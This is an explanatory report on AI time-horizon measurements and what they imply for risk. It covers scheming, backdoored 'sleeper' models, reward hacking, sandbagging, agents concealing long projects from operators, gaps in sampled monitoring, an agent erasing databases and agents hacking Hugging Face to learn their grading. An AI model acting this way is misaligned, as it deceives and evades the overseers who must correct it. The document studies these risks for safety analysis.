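In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's researchers judged that none of the work they reviewed was ready to be added to the projects. Common faults included missing tests and poor documentation. A person would have needed about 26 minutes on average to fix each attempt that had passed, so the model's work was still useful.

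That study was small and used a model from early 2025. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 contributions by AI models. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. METR had adjusted that figure because the maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human contributions that their projects had merged. The models were still at a disadvantage because they had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments and try again.

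A benchmark score can therefore overstate the amount of usable work by a factor of two, even without cheating or faulty tests. The factor could be smaller for newer models, whose work these maintainers did not review.

### People who work with agents

Most agents used at work have a person watching them at least part of the time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of whom used agents daily. How long these developers could leave an agent alone depended on the work they did to oversee it. Before a run, they set limits on what the agent could do and agreed on a plan with it. They then watched it work and reviewed the result.

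The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. METR's reviews suggest that relying on tests in this way is risky. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and all were regular users. The interviews therefore show what experienced users do, but not how common each habit is.

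People also give each agent less attention as they run more at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR tested whether AI saves developers time, rather than whether it can complete tasks alone. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

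By early 2026, the result of METR's first trial was out of date. In an update that February, METR estimated that returning developers needed 18% less time with AI and new participants needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR considered the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers didn't submit tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions another approach, which is to estimate time savings from the transcripts of coding agents.

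### Naam's comparison

The largest claimed gap between benchmarks and real work comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam. Naam compares the success rates published by OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmark trends would predict. He was already skeptical that AI will rapidly improve itself, the subject of *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

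Naam's benchmark figures rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Naam uses the relationship between ECI scores and METR horizons, in models that have both, to estimate the 80%-success horizons of models that METR hasn't measured. One estimate, for the best models on September 1, is 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is fairly close to the 16 minutes implied by the company's two groups of tasks.

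Naam gives two other pairs of ratios. The hours in the table follow if the same internal horizons underlie all three pairs.

| Source of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's 12 minutes | Compared with Google's 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the company's own model | 33 times (6.6 hours) | 41 times (6.2 hours) |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times (22 hours) | 114 times (17 hours) |
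| ECI estimate for the best models on September 1 | 133 times (26.7 hours) | 177 times (26.7 hours) |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because its 6.2 and 6.6 hours are consistent with METR's November results, which suggest an 80% horizon of four and a half to seven hours. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is far above that range, so Naam's three-digit ratios mostly show that some extrapolations exceeded the benchmark results. The ratios of 33 and 41 show how much longer horizons are on the benchmark than in work inside the companies.

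Using an 80% success threshold also makes the gap look larger. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours are about 12 times the 2 hours and 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. Naam's claim that internal horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast also depends on using the 80% threshold. In OpenAI's figures, the 80% horizon barely changed between March and October, but the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6.

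### Replies to Naam

Critics have pointed out that some delegated tasks are impossible. For example, an experiment may need data that doesn't exist, or a bug may be in another company's software. To reach 80% overall, an agent must complete 0.8/0.9 ≈ 89% of the possible tasks if one task in ten is impossible, and all of them if one in five is.

The next table shows the effect on a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours on feasible tasks, assuming its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did.

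| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours | 5 hours |
| 10% | 21 hours | 2 hours 9 minutes |
| 15% | 17.5 hours | 56 minutes |
| 20% | 14.5 hours | None |

A modest share of impossible tasks could thus explain most of the gap at 80%, but not the gap at 50%. The same model would complete about 86% of feasible tasks lasting two to four hours, so nearly half of all tasks of that length would have to be impossible to lower its success rate to OpenAI's 46%. That is hard to believe, given that agents complete 79% of the monitoring work.

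People may also delegate harder work as models improve. This could hide progress even among tasks of the same estimated length, if researchers gave agents routine three-hour jobs in March and difficult ones in October. Data on Codex users outside OpenAI makes such a shift plausible. Johnston and colleagues found that in the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. But researchers could also have learned which jobs not to give agents, which would make progress look faster than it was.

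The ECI predicts a time horizon only indirectly, because models with different strengths can get similar scores. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on the software part Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Converting the overall scores to time horizons would give Astra the longer horizon on METR's tasks, even though those tasks are mostly software. This objection matters less for the comparison at 50%, which uses METR's measurement directly.

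Companies may also differ. Naam had detailed data from OpenAI and Google but little from Anthropic, which has published less, and critics suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead. Fable 5.2's 17-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's staff tasks is some evidence for this. But to make up a factor of 12, Anthropic would need to be about 3.6 doublings ahead of OpenAI, which is 13 months at METR's current rate.

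Google's assessment is closer to Naam's view. In its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found that some parts of AI research are being automated but humans remain involved.

### What could reconcile the figures

METR's and OpenAI's task times may not be directly comparable. METR's times are for a skilled person who is new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, its two-hour tasks would take a newcomer much longer. On METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Multiplying OpenAI's 2 hours and 13 minutes by those factors gives 11 to 40 hours, a range that includes METR's figure of 27 hours.

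Insiders' familiarity with their work and impossible tasks could together explain both the 50% and 80% horizons. If a newcomer needs ten times as long as an insider and one delegated task in ten is impossible, a model with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes on insiders' work. It would complete 44% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, close to OpenAI's figures of 46% and 35%.

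This shows that the benchmark and the internal records can both be right, but it doesn't show that these are the true causes. The two assumed numbers could be chosen freely, and other pairs would fit about as well. Stricter grading would also shorten the internal horizons, since a researcher can reject work that a test would pass. Kinniment and colleagues found that models did worse on tasks that use more computing, which would also shorten the internal horizons if internal jobs use more computing than METR's tasks.

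A company could separate these causes with a random sample of the tasks its staff delegate. Before the agent starts, the person assigning each task would estimate how long it would take them and record whether they are sure it can be done. For some tasks, an insider and a newcomer would both do the work and record their times. Staff would grade the agent's result twice, once with automatic tests and once by deciding whether they would use it. Giving the same sample to each new model would also show how much of the growth since March came from the models and how much from changes in what people delegate.

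## Which dangers depend on long-term planning

Whether an agent can work alone for two hours or for 27 also matters for safety, because some of the harms people fear most from AI would be long projects. An agent trying to gain lasting control of money and computers against its operators' wishes would have to obtain money, rent servers, copy itself onto them, keep paying the bills and avoid discovery for months. Each step would depend on earlier ones, and one missed payment could end the project.

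The argument that a short time horizon prevents such harms goes as follows:

1. Gaining lasting power or resources against people's wishes takes many dependent steps over days or months.
2. AI systems fail more often as tasks get longer.
3. A system whose time horizon is much shorter than such a project will therefore probably fail at it.

In January 2025, when the best horizons were no more than about an hour, experts agreed that existing systems posed no meaningful risk of actively escaping human control, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *The “Length” of “Horizons”* explains that METR hoped the trend in horizons would give advance warning of dangerous capabilities. But the length of a dangerous project such as seizing power is a guess, because METR can't hire people to do it and time them, as it can for software repairs.

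### Harms that need no long horizon

An agent with access to important files can do serious damage with one command. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that erased databases.

People who misuse AI can also supply the long-term plan themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect businesses to adopt AI slowly, but point out that attackers don't have to wait for an organization to change its procedures. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software in an afternoon, that may be all the help an attacker needs. In a biological attack, a model might provide missing information in a few short answers, while a person spends months obtaining materials, equipment and practical skill.

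Other harms build up from many short interactions. An AI companion can harm a troubled user through repeated flattery without planning beyond its next reply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that limited systems can become hard to control when people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate is less reassuring if an agent can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The psychologist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's 50% threshold does not address reliability. Unreliability is a good reason not to let an agent manage a company's accounts, but an attacker may need to succeed only once.

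Real attempts are not independent. An agent might have a 5% success rate because it always gets into one computer system in 20 and never into the others. Fifty attempts on a single system would have a 5% chance of at least one success, while one attempt on each of 50 systems would have about a 92% chance. Claude Opus 4.6's results on METR's tasks fall between this all-or-nothing pattern and full independence. Of 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to Cotra.

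Failures can also have consequences. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to the agent being shut down with probability *d*. The chance that the agent ever succeeds is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a system can keep trying until it is shut down, its chance of eventually succeeding is 34% when one failure in ten leads to a shutdown, and about 10% when half of them do. Detecting failed attempts can therefore matter as much as making each attempt harder.

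For very long projects, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the success curve. The next table assumes a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the slopes that match GPT-5's results, and 50 independent attempts that nobody stops.

| Length of project | Curve | One attempt | At least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | Logistic | 18% | Over 99% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | Weibull | 10% | 99% |
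| 2,000 hours (a working year) | Logistic | 2.8% | 76% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | Weibull | 0.0004% | 0.02% |

The argument that short horizons prevent year-long harmful projects therefore relies on a part of the curve that METR's older tasks don't cover.

### What weakens or strengthens the limit

If Cotra is right that many large projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a team of agents could divide a long, harmful project among themselves. A person could also do the planning. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examine Google's report that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. That prompt was thousands of lines long, so people may have supplied much of the plan. A criminal could likewise plan a harmful project and have agents carry it out.

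The limit will also weaken as time horizons grow. A 27-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours after about 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at METR's November 2026 rate.

However, a secret project is harder than a software task of the same length. If an agent's operators have a 2% chance of discovering the project each day, the chance that it stays hidden for 180 days is under 3%. An agent rebuilding a compiler can run thousands of tests, but an agent hiding a project has no comparable way to check how suspicious its operators have become. It would have to judge that from few signs, in a situation it has never practiced, and one wrong guess might end the project.

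An agent would also need skills that coding tests don't measure. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon on software would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes on screen-based work, though an agent can often use a command line instead. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) treats the ability to work within an organization as separate from technical ability. An excellent programmer, whether a person or an agent, may not know who has to approve a payment.

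The planning horizon a system needs to cause harm depends partly on the safeguards it faces. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better safeguards raise the level of ability a system would need to escape control.

### Ability and aims

A system can have a long time horizon without a long goal horizon (distant aims). For example, an agent could work for a month with no aim beyond making the tests pass. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could complete tasks of any length.

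Short tasks can also have distant aims. When a user asks for help building a bomb, developers want the model to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this example to show that developers already train models to take account of the distant future. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he examined whether a model might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model would need a goal extending beyond its training episodes.

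Carlsmith defines an episode as the period in which an action's consequences can affect training. Suppose training rewards an agent for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes of each action. Coins collected later can't affect the reward, so training doesn't directly push the agent to care about them. But the agent could still learn a beyond-episode goal, such as collecting as many coins as possible over all time, because an agent with that goal might collect just as many in the first ten minutes.

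Developers may be wrong about how long an episode is. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could each day take one point for itself or give ten points to the next day's agent. Developers could call each day an episode, and simple agents trained with one method did learn to take the point. But with another method, Q-learning, two of five agents learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, so training had led them to act for the benefit of later days.

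### Would longer training tasks lengthen goals?

Carlsmith gives arguments for and against the idea that training on month-long episodes makes a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. Such training doesn't reward the model for caring about what happens a century later, and it penalizes the model for sacrificing reward within the month. But it also gives the model more practice at predicting distant consequences and choosing actions because of them. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals at least somewhat more likely, while admitting that part of this view is a hazy intuition.

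Training on short episodes could also produce long-term goals. A company that wants higher profits in three years can't wait that long to evaluate each action, so it might have people judge each action by its likely long-term effect. They might reward a plan that raises profits without noticing that it also causes pollution. The intended goal would then earn the same reward as any other goal that leads to the same choices.

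A month-long episode could be dangerous even if the model has no goals beyond the episode. A model whose only goal is reward within the month would have a reason to help take over the reward process if doing so increased that reward.

Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and has been trained by standard methods on varied long tasks. This is a personal judgment, not a measured rate. Researchers could test part of the argument by training two copies of a model on similar work, where consequences arrive after an hour for one copy and after a month for the other. They would then let both copies choose between a small gain during the episode and a larger one after it. If the copy trained on longer episodes gave up more reward than the other for the later gain, that would be evidence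 of a longer goal horizon, whereas completing longer tasks would not.

### Why a distant goal could stay hidden

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* how a model with a goal that conflicts with what people want could pass through training. They say a system plans toward an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favors.

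PlaNet, an earlier AI agent, learned to represent its current situation, predict what its actions would do and estimate the resulting reward. It then compared many imagined sequences of actions and chose one with a high predicted reward. If the reward estimate were wrong, better predictions of what actions do could make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

Ngo and colleagues describe three ways training could produce misaligned goals. People may reward convincing answers instead of true ones. A model may learn to aim at the recorded reward itself, or to value something that often comes with success, such as acquiring resources. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so many long-term goals would give a system reasons to seek power.

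Whether training exposes a model's unwanted goal depends on how far ahead the model plans. For example, a model might aim to maximize a shop's sales while its trainers reward honest product descriptions. If it considers only the next sale, it will exaggerate and lose reward, and training will correct it. If it plans further ahead, it may write honest descriptions during training so that its goal isn't changed, then exaggerate afterward. To do this, it must be able to tell whether it is being trained or used.

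Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models to behave well in training and badly once the date in the prompt changed. In the largest models, the bad behavior often survived safety training. The experiment shows that hidden behavior can persist, but not that it would arise on its own. When Ngo and colleagues wrote, it was an open question whether existing models plan toward internal goals. Researchers have since traced look-ahead in language models, but it is much too short to settle the question.

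### The proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

In the *Science* paper *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued for restricting AI agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do, before such agents exist. The group includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. If people can withhold the reward that an agent aims to maximize, the agent has a strong incentive to take away that ability, given the chance. According to Cohen and colleagues, long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control.

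*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, proposes that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them and require reporting. It doesn't rely on testing because it argues that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. To find out whether a system would escape control, testers have to give it an opportunity to do so, but a real opportunity is dangerous and a capable system may recognize a fake one.

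It is difficult to decide which systems to restrict. METR's time horizon measures the ability to complete long tasks, which customers pay for, but it doesn't measure a system's goals. A rule about training could also miss agents whose long-term planning comes from the scaffold. Carlsmith suggests that developers may pursue distant aims this way, by combining models whose training didn't reward them for reaching those aims.

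*Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by their sequences of autonomous actions. Actions are easier to count than plans, but their number is a poor measure of danger. An agent can erase a database in one action, while the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" took 98 actions and achieved almost nothing.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restricting access to AI would also apply to much of this proposal. They object to limits based on expected rather than demonstrated harm, and to burdens on companies that did not cause the harm. The second objection is weaker here, since a developer who builds an agent that escapes control is directly responsible for it. They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, so rivals can catch up within months and enforcement has to become increasingly intrusive. They would rather invest in resilience, such as better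 security for hospitals and power grids.

The two sides disagree most about evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan want a stronger justification when nobody has clear evidence that the harm will occur. Cohen and colleagues think waiting for it may be unsafe, because a sufficiently capable agent would hide its intentions until it could act on them.

### Supervising longer runs

Longer unattended runs give an agent more time to act before anyone looks, and leave people more to check. The "Alex Turner" agent took its 98 actions in 22 minutes. At that rate, a day-long run would contain about 6,400 actions. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take almost 18 hours.

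Checking a sample is quicker but can miss a plan spread over many steps. If ten of the 6,400 actions were part of a harmful plan and the reviewer read a random 5%, the chance of seeing at least one of them would be about 40%. That action might look harmless on its own, as copying a file would to a reviewer who didn't know where the agent later sent it.

Teams of agents make oversight harder. The management scholar Tom Davenport argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents at once and that governments should outlaw large swarms. The limit of ten is his opinion rather than a measured result. Automated monitors can read far more than people can, but they have to recognize which combinations of actions matter.

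Reading an agent's chain of thought helps, but it can't reveal planning that the model doesn't write down. GPT-6 Astra can probably do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes without written reasoning, which might be enough to choose a misleading report or decide which evidence to omit, but not to keep track of a month-long plan. Ngo and colleagues add that future systems could act too fast for people to follow, or invent acceptable reasons for harmful plans, which would make their written reasoning misleading.

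### The case that task length says little about power

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a broader reason to doubt the link between planning horizons and danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people and organizations will remain in control. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. An agent that could plan a year ahead still couldn't spend the web shop's money without access to the shop's bank account.

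*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. A new ability has large effects only after companies build products, users learn to use them, and organizations and laws change. These stages can be slow. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the cost of not modernizing is enormous. Each stage also gives people a chance to intervene.

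Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that more computation will bring a decisive advantage in predicting world events, as it did in chess. They think trained teams with simple tools already come close to the best possible forecasts. If so, plans for years ahead would soon run into unpredictable events, however long the planner could work without error.

They argue that people can control AI systems without a scientific breakthrough and without first making the systems' goals match human ones. Restricted access and monitoring would limit what a badly behaved agent could do, whether its goals were short-term or long-term.

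Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues accept that Google's operating system adds to the evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Their case does not depend on agents being unable to complete long tasks. Experience up to 2025 fits their view that task length and real-world impact can diverge. In *Where is my ten minute AGI?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI asked why people still wrote so many of their own emails when AI could do many hour-long tasks.

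*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that control is enough to keep it safe. Slow adoption is also weak protection against an agent that breaks into systems instead of waiting to be given access.

External limits work only if people maintain them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how, in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in an evaluation got access to the internet and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Their goal was immediate and didn't require a plan lasting months. To judge how dangerous an agent is, its overseers therefore need to know not only its horizon but also what it can access and how quickly they could stop it.

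## How horizon measurements are used to judge risk

An evaluator can argue that a model is safe by showing that it couldn't cause a certain harm even if it tried. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, and the argument from short time horizons is one example.

### METR's 2025 reports

METR tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, for two abilities that it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. One is making AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI. The other is rogue replication, in which a system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people, and avoids being shut down. If a model has neither ability, METR thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low, though other routes to one may exist.

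Both dangers could arise inside a company before it releases a model, so METR also had to consider models that didn't exist yet. Its GPT-5 assessment covered further improvements up to the size of the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR later called this definition circular, because it assumed the size of the improvement that the assessment should have predicted. The November assessment instead covered the next six months of development and went as follows:

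1. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes.
2. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible horizons and growth rates for OpenAI's models.
3. It extended each growth rate into the future, assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release.
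4. It took a value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026.
5. It adopted 20 hours as a more cautious limit, because most other reasonable extrapolations stayed below that.

METR judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would be unlikely to have either ability. It presented 20 hours as a level that was still safe, not as the threshold for danger.

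The judgment depended partly on reliability. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, so a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks, and people would have to check its work. If checking and correcting a piece of code takes people a tenth as long as writing it themselves, the work can't go more than ten times faster, however quickly the agent writes. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, because police and fraud-prevention teams would be working against the system.

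METR also relied on evidence that agents do worse at ordinary work than on tests. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. METR therefore treated the measured horizon as a rough upper limit on what a model could do in practice.

Several alternative analyses gave longer horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

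| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leaving out seven tasks that seemed faulty | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting reward hacks as successes | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | about 5 hours 15 minutes |

METR considered even the last figure far from concerning. However, that figure's confidence interval extends to 17.4 hours, which is close to the 20-hour limit even without allowing for six months of progress.

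The argument also relied on trusting OpenAI, which told METR that it had not suppressed relevant abilities or trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR did not verify this. In a sample of 81 runs, METR found no sign that the model had considered underperforming on purpose, but said it might not have seen such signs even if the model had done so.

### How 2026 compares

METR has changed its tasks since then, so comparing the 2025 limits with newer results requires converting them. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the revised suite, TH1.1, than on the original, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 11% longer. At those two ratios, the projection of 13 hours and 25 minutes becomes roughly 15 to 21 hours on TH1.1, and the 20-hour limit becomes roughly 22 to 31 hours.

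In early 2026, the estimated horizon was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. These estimates for Anthropic's models were close to the worst case that METR had projected for OpenAI's models. METR's November figure of 27 hours falls within the converted range for the 20-hour limit, although it comes from yet another set of tasks.

The best public models are therefore about as capable as the strongest models that METR's 2025 argument covered. To repeat the argument, METR would have to look six months further ahead. At the growth rate METR currently estimates, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 86 hours in that time, or almost 200 at the fast end of the interval. METR would need a new reason to consider an 86-hour horizon safe.

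### When a test suite runs out

To argue that a model is harmless because it lacks dangerous abilities (an inability argument), evaluators need tasks that the model fails. A result such as "at least 16 hours" is only a lower bound on the model's ability, so it can support a claim that the model is dangerous but not that it is harmless.

METR's suite was already running short of long tasks in November 2025. To estimate the longest horizon the suite could measure, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best agent on every task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Both figures are too high, because choosing the best agent on each task also selects for luck. The suite could hardly have detected a 20-hour horizon, the level on which the argument relied. METR did have two longer, manually scored tasks, a program for planning when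 and where to stargaze and a text adventure game. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each, but two tasks are little evidence for such an important conclusion.

A model's time horizon depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that, on March 1, 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on large software tasks that are easy to check. This assumed a good scaffold and a budget close to the cost of human labor. The horizon at 90% reliability was probably much shorter. If the estimate is right, METR's measured horizon was not an upper limit for this kind of work. A safety threshold stated in hours would therefore have to specify the tasks and the success rate.

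Companies can supply other evidence, but outsiders can't always rely on it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it fully. METR still agreed with the conclusion, citing its own tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. The lack of public reports is weak evidence about models that a company uses only internally.

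Evaluators can also measure how much a model helps people, as METR did in its eight-hour pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. These experiments don't run out of difficult tasks as quickly, because a better assistant can still save time on a task both models can do. But they measure only one task, and each attempt takes a person a working day.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more than a dozen measures that companies could track during normal work, such as how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert the research process. They are particularly interested in the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. For example, if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more faults in AI-written work, the gap would probably be growing. A time horizon can't show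 the oversight gap, since the same agent might work under careful review at one company and almost none at another.

### Automated AI research

Most of METR's tasks resemble parts of AI research, such as fixing code or making a training script faster. An agent that could complete such work over days or weeks might help build a better agent, which could then do more of the work on the next one, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. This is why evaluators treat a longer horizon as an early sign of automated research. METR (2026) tracks recursive self-improvement mainly to forecast how capable future systems will be, and notes that people disagree about the term. Some apply it to any contribution AI makes to improving AI, and others only to a strong feedback loop.

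Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a more than 60% chance that AI research without human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. He describes this as a reluctant conclusion from public information.

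Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold based on the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the July 2026 version. The company reaches the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" when two things are true:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
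- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A company could cross this threshold while its agents still fail many long tasks, as long as they save researchers enough time. Anthropic has had trouble deciding whether it has crossed the threshold. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two in the private version, where it also said that this estimate was more likely too high than too low and that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

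METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026 to measure the speed-up. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. The table compares the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the earlier pace.

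| Estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, on well-specified tasks | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's models, on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

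METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold could therefore depend on how it counts the other causes. It also depends on the earlier rate used for comparison, which METR acknowledges may have been unusually slow.

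Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say when they relied on redacted material. It also warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

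Brinsa objects that the public received the conclusion without the evidence. METR's independence had other limits. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities research, and one member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment, but it noted that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

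Private data also strengthens the case for the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Time horizons for public models would not reflect such progress until the company released the models.

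### How fast the researchers would have to be

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubled pace could imply a speed-up of researchers close to the tenfold level that METR named as a danger in 2025.

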